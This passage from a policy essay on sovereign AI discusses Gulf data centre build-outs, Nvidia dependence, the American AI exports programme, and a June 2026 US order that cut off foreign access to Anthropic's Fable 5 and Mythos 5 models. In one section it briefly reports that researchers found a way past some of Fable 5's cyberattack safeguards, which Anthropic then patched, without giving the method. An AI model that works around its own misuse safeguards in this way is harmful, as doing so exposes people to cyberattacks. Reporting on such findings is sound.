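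Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on grounds similar to Chavez's warning about Gulf money. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which she called a Trump crypto company, and cited reported concerns about technology reaching China. Freifeld notes that Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined. In November 2026 members of Congress were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, although Hancock reports that the executive branch still controls export licences.

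### What the Gulf has switched on

Far less computing capacity is running than has been announced. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described this capacity as expected. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia allows about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips, more than forty times as many as in the Jean Zay upgrade, and each chip would be much faster.

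The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the original plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, perhaps with some buildings underground, and to add air defences, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work is progressing as planned. Keeping computing at home protects a government from some foreign decisions, but in this case it also put valuable equipment within range of a hostile neighbour.

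In Saudi Arabia, Humain was serving customers from new systems with AMD chips and Cisco networking by the end of August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. AWS's separate Saudi cloud region was ready to launch before the end of the year, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*. In October Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with large deployments from the middle of 2027. Humain then arranged $667 million in financing with the Saudi fund Infra, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.

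The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. About 60 percent of the new capacity will therefore go to a foreign tenant, which fits poorly with the idea of a sovereign asset for national models. The arrangement may still be good business, and rent could help pay for the Saudi share, but a government that owns a data centre gives up control of any computing time it promises to someone else.

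### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's Index, or about 49 of roughly 109. The true share is probably higher, because some projects have not disclosed their chips. Ten countries account for around 90 percent of disclosed sovereign AI investment, and the Middle East and East Asia together account for more than 80 percent. Gulf spending therefore makes up a large part of any total, although most governments could only afford something closer to the French or Indian approach.

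The Index lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. That would be almost $900,000 per chip, compared with about $30,000 at Jean Zay, so the budget must cover much more than hardware.

The same project shows a limit to CNAS's claim that national data centres only shift dependence from one layer of the American stack to another. The claim fits Jean Zay, where the French state avoids American cloud companies but needs Nvidia's chips. In Abu Dhabi, the government's data stays in the emirate, but the government still depends on American companies at both layers, because Oracle operates the cloud and Nvidia supplies the chips.

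Switching from Nvidia to AMD still leaves a buyer dependent on American suppliers. France's Adastra2, a €25 million addition to another national supercomputer, uses AMD chips in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine, and Humain has paired AMD with Cisco. These choices give both buyers some protection if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but Washington can restrict exports from all three suppliers.

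## The American offer of sovereign AI and the June 2026 cutoff

American control over exports is one reason governments want sovereign AI. Yet since 2025 the Trump administration has offered to help them get it, using American technology. In his February 2026 essay, Chavez called the difference between this offer and what many partners want the "sovereignty gap".

The offer comes mainly from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and its director, Michael Kratsios. A partner country would decide how to configure its AI systems and which rules govern their use, and a local company might build and run the data centre. The advanced chips, the best models and much of the cloud infrastructure would remain American. Chavez describes this as sovereignty at the deployment layer and accepts that it will satisfy some countries. It does much less for a government whose main worry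 is that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or use American technology as leverage in another dispute.

Chavez thinks any American administration would face a version of this problem because the United States supplies so much of the stack. But the gap widens when partners stop trusting Washington, and he thinks tariff disputes and doubts about American commitments to allies have widened it.

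### What Kratsios promised in Delhi

In the week Chavez's essay appeared, Kratsios told the India AI Impact Summit that American companies could give countries infrastructure, data and models under their own control: "they build it; it's yours". He argued that waiting to build a full domestic stack was a trap, since the gap between countries with and without AI was growing quickly. He said governments should instead buy the best technology now and develop their own companies alongside it. Under a National Champions Initiative, those domestic companies could join the American export packages. Kratsios listed sources of help, including American development and export-credit agencies, a World Bank fund and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps.

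In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Chavez agreed that most countries can't delay adopting AI until they are self-sufficient. He took "it's yours" as a serious promise about where the equipment would be and who would run it. But the owner would still depend on American chips and models, and would have to meet security requirements that Washington could revise. Chavez also doubted that American companies wanted to sell on these terms, because they earn most of their money from managed services and paid access to models. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can afford to import American systems while building their own industries, but he expected poorer countries to manage only the imports.

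### How the exports programme works

The United States makes the offer mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs under an executive order. Consortia of American companies assemble packages covering hardware, data, models, security and applications. If Commerce approves a package, US officials offer it to foreign governments and customers from a "menu". The sellers may also get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains.

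Commerce took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, will let companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

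Salesforce, one of the 33, is offering AI agents that run on its own platform and cloud architecture. This looks more like a rented service than infrastructure a foreign government would own, which supports Chavez's doubt about ownership. Other packages may differ.

Commerce also controls exports. On the day it named the consortia, it announced new limits on chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and licence requirements for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Most allies have little to fear from these restrictions, but the department that promotes the packages can also change the conditions for buying them.

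Chavez thinks the programme would be most useful in poorer countries where Chinese companies offer cheap, ready-made systems and American ones see little profit. In India, where American cloud companies are already expanding, it could slow deals that would happen anyway and make them more political. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, likewise warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue on its own.

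### What the offer leaves out

When Commerce asked companies for advice on the programme, several raised concerns that Chavez thinks came from their foreign customers. Some were about control over data, computing, models and deployment, which a well-designed package can provide. But the companies also asked what would happen if the US government cut off a service and how far American legal powers would reach, which only the government can answer.

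OSTP has not guaranteed partners continued access or offered them exit rights, which would let them move their data and software elsewhere and keep operating if American policy changed. It also hasn't said whether partners could run Chinese models on American infrastructure, a choice many governments consider central to sovereignty.

Pax Silica, an American-led declaration among countries that supply different parts of the AI industry, from minerals and energy to chips and models, comes closest to answering the question of continuity. It aims to reduce "excessive dependencies", which Chavez takes to mean mainly dependence on China. He sees more promise in it than in the exports programme, because a country that makes something the others need has leverage. Washington would damage its own supply chain by cutting off such a partner. But the signatories promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted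 partners access to the full stack, and many countries have nothing to contribute that the others couldn't replace.

The legal problem is harder to fix because the CLOUD Act covers whatever is in an American provider's "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are in the customer's country. If customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, the provider has less to hand over, but American authorities can still demand the data. Chavez therefore thinks the best protection is to leave the most sensitive work to a domestically controlled operator. Even close allies worry about this. Chatham House cites a November 2025 white paper in which the Canadian government called foreign legal claims a risk to the country's data sovereignty.

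In CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (April 2026), Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, Chavez's co-authors on the Sovereign AI Index, proposed that the exports programme help pay for confidential computing. This technology keeps data hidden even from the cloud provider that processes it, but it couldn't keep a service running if the US government ordered the provider to stop. Scanlon and Chilukuri acknowledged that fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown, but two months later Commerce cut off foreign access to two leading models.

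### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

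Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, so the finding did not justify a recall. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

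Commerce told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it now needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this was lawful. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but not the model itself, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. If using a model counts as exporting it, Commerce could require a licence for foreign access to any model that an American company hosts.

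The order took effect just before a G7 summit in France. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said "We are a trusted partner," according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to ones that discriminated against allies. The EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica when the order came. Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", pleaded for access and promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reported. He also discussed with other leaders and AI executives whether "trusted partners" could get the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Europe was already pushing for sovereignty, and the Commission had published a package of measures earlier that month, but the order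 gave supporters of sovereignty an example that was hard to dismiss.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic said were all American. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

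In return, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises US officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are all to the US government, and none of the published terms gives foreign customers advance notice of another suspension or a way to appeal one.

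### Whether foreigners were the target

In a footnote to his June essay, Chavez cautions that Commerce may have used export controls mainly to get Anthropic to take the models offline, and may not have meant to single out foreigners.

There is some support for this. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The administration was also restricting a rival's model, but not by nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, at the administration's request. When Commerce eased the order, it restored access for foreign employees of approved organisations, which it would be unlikely to do if their nationality were the main concern. But the organisations it approved were American, so foreign institutions still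 had to wait.

If Chavez's suspicion is right, the episode should worry allies more. A government can try to reassure Washington about its own conduct, but it can do little about a quarrel between Washington and an American company. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but reportedly lost access along with everyone else.

### Managed interdependence

Chavez responded in late June with *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay in his newsletter, Consensus Drift. He argued that OSTP was selling sovereignty, the State Department was calling it a trap, and Commerce had shown that access to the best models depended on American decisions. He proposed "managed interdependence", a term Tanner, Kerry and colleagues also use. Under this approach, the United States would accept sovereignty as a legitimate basis for partnership with any country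 that isn't an adversary. Allies would pool their capabilities in an open ecosystem, as in his earlier idea of digital solidarity, and help build the shared technology as well as buy it.

Chavez also calls for assurance, which he finds missing from both OSTP's and State's positions. He says partners need to know that access, licences and policy commitments will outlast an election or a political quarrel. But he stops short of calling for a guarantee, because he thinks the United States shouldn't have to keep supplying a country that becomes an adversary or uses American technology against it. He admits he doesn't know how allies would react to this condition.

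Chavez's exception would not have covered the June order. Nobody had accused France or Britain of becoming an adversary, and the stated problem was a weakness in the model's safeguards, which matters whoever the user is. Any American government will want to keep the power to withdraw a dangerous model, so a realistic assurance also needs a safety exception. Allies would need some protection against misuse of that exception. One option is to let Washington suspend a model for allied users only if it also suspends it for Americans.

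Americans also lost access in June, but only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. The disruption in the United States probably helped bring the models back quickly. If AI companies develop reliable nationality checks, a future order could affect foreigners alone, and Washington would be under less pressure to lift it.

An assurance also has to bind the department that can break it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A promise from OSTP or the State Department means little if Commerce can act without consulting either. The measures Chavez suggested in February are more credible, particularly exit rights. A customer that has its data and software in portable form can leave without relying on Washington's goodwill,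 although it may have to use a worse model.

Experts who met at a Stanford and Carnegie workshop five days after the order were also doubtful. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, concludes that partners often don't see the United States as credible over the long term, and that without trust, mutual leverage matters more than assurances. India could bargain with its data and Brazil with its energy, but a country may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives. The UAE, which won licence-free access to chips in July, had money and cheap electricity to offer. Countries with little to trade are therefore likely to get the weakest assurances, and they are also the least able to build a substitute.

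### The case against sovereignty as a goal

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap on 23 June, while foreigners were still cut off from both models. According to the Consensus Drift essay, he argued that countries trying to own their computing, data and models would build small copies of last year's technology and fall a generation behind. He called the likely result "synchronized mediocrity". He preferred "innovation sovereignty", the power to create something new within a trusted coalition such as Pax Silica. Two days later the United States announced initiatives to expand Pax Silica (Combs 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

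Chavez agrees with Helberg's warning about self-sufficiency, but it applies only to the few governments trying to own the whole stack. Chavez also objects that Helberg applies to governments a theory of how start-ups escape competition. A state may build something for a fallback, legal control or a stronger bargaining position, even if the project never makes a profit. Helberg assumes that the coalition will be trustworthy but doesn't explain what would restrain its most powerful member.

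The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects even to the milder kind of sovereignty that OSTP offers. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar distinguishes self-sufficiency from control over the terms on which foreign AI operates in a country, and calls both protectionism. Her example is Britain, which welcomes American suppliers but plans to favour computing infrastructure on British soil. She argues that a server's location doesn't make it secure, and that such rules divide democracies that should be competing with China together. She also blames Washington's tariffs for making sovereignty elsewhere look like self-defence. In a government study she cites, British companies gave American protectionism as a reason for wanting domestic AI.

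Chavez accepts that some sovereignty rules are disguised trade barriers, and like Omaar he wants partners to be more than customers. Unlike her, he considers control a legitimate demand that the United States should try to meet. The June order partly supports both views. A British data centre would not have kept Fable 5 running, so Omaar is right that location alone achieves little. But a British operator with its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected, and Omaar gives too little weight to that kind of control.

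Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, is more concerned about militarisation. He distinguishes strong sovereignty, where every part of the stack is domestic, from weak sovereignty, where trusted allies control some of it. He fears that governments pursuing strong sovereignty will put AI under security agencies and large state-backed companies because these have the clearances and capital. Military projects would then crowd out work on health or climate, and open research would suffer. Frazier expects countries to move from weak to strong sovereignty because dependence will become politically intolerable.

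Chavez doubts that most countries could make that move. The evidence on Frazier's other fears is mixed. Chatham House finds that national security is a pressing motive for most countries and a heavy focus of Israel's strategy. But governments rarely cited defence in Chavez's 2024 survey, and most national models are open, the opposite of what Frazier feared.

Frazier proposes that governments put a share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 percent, into independent funds for public-interest AI. He also wants agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and must justify withholding it. Countries that accept more transparency would get more advanced access. Such agreements come close to the assurance Chavez wants. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department barred every foreign user first and then decided whom to readmit.
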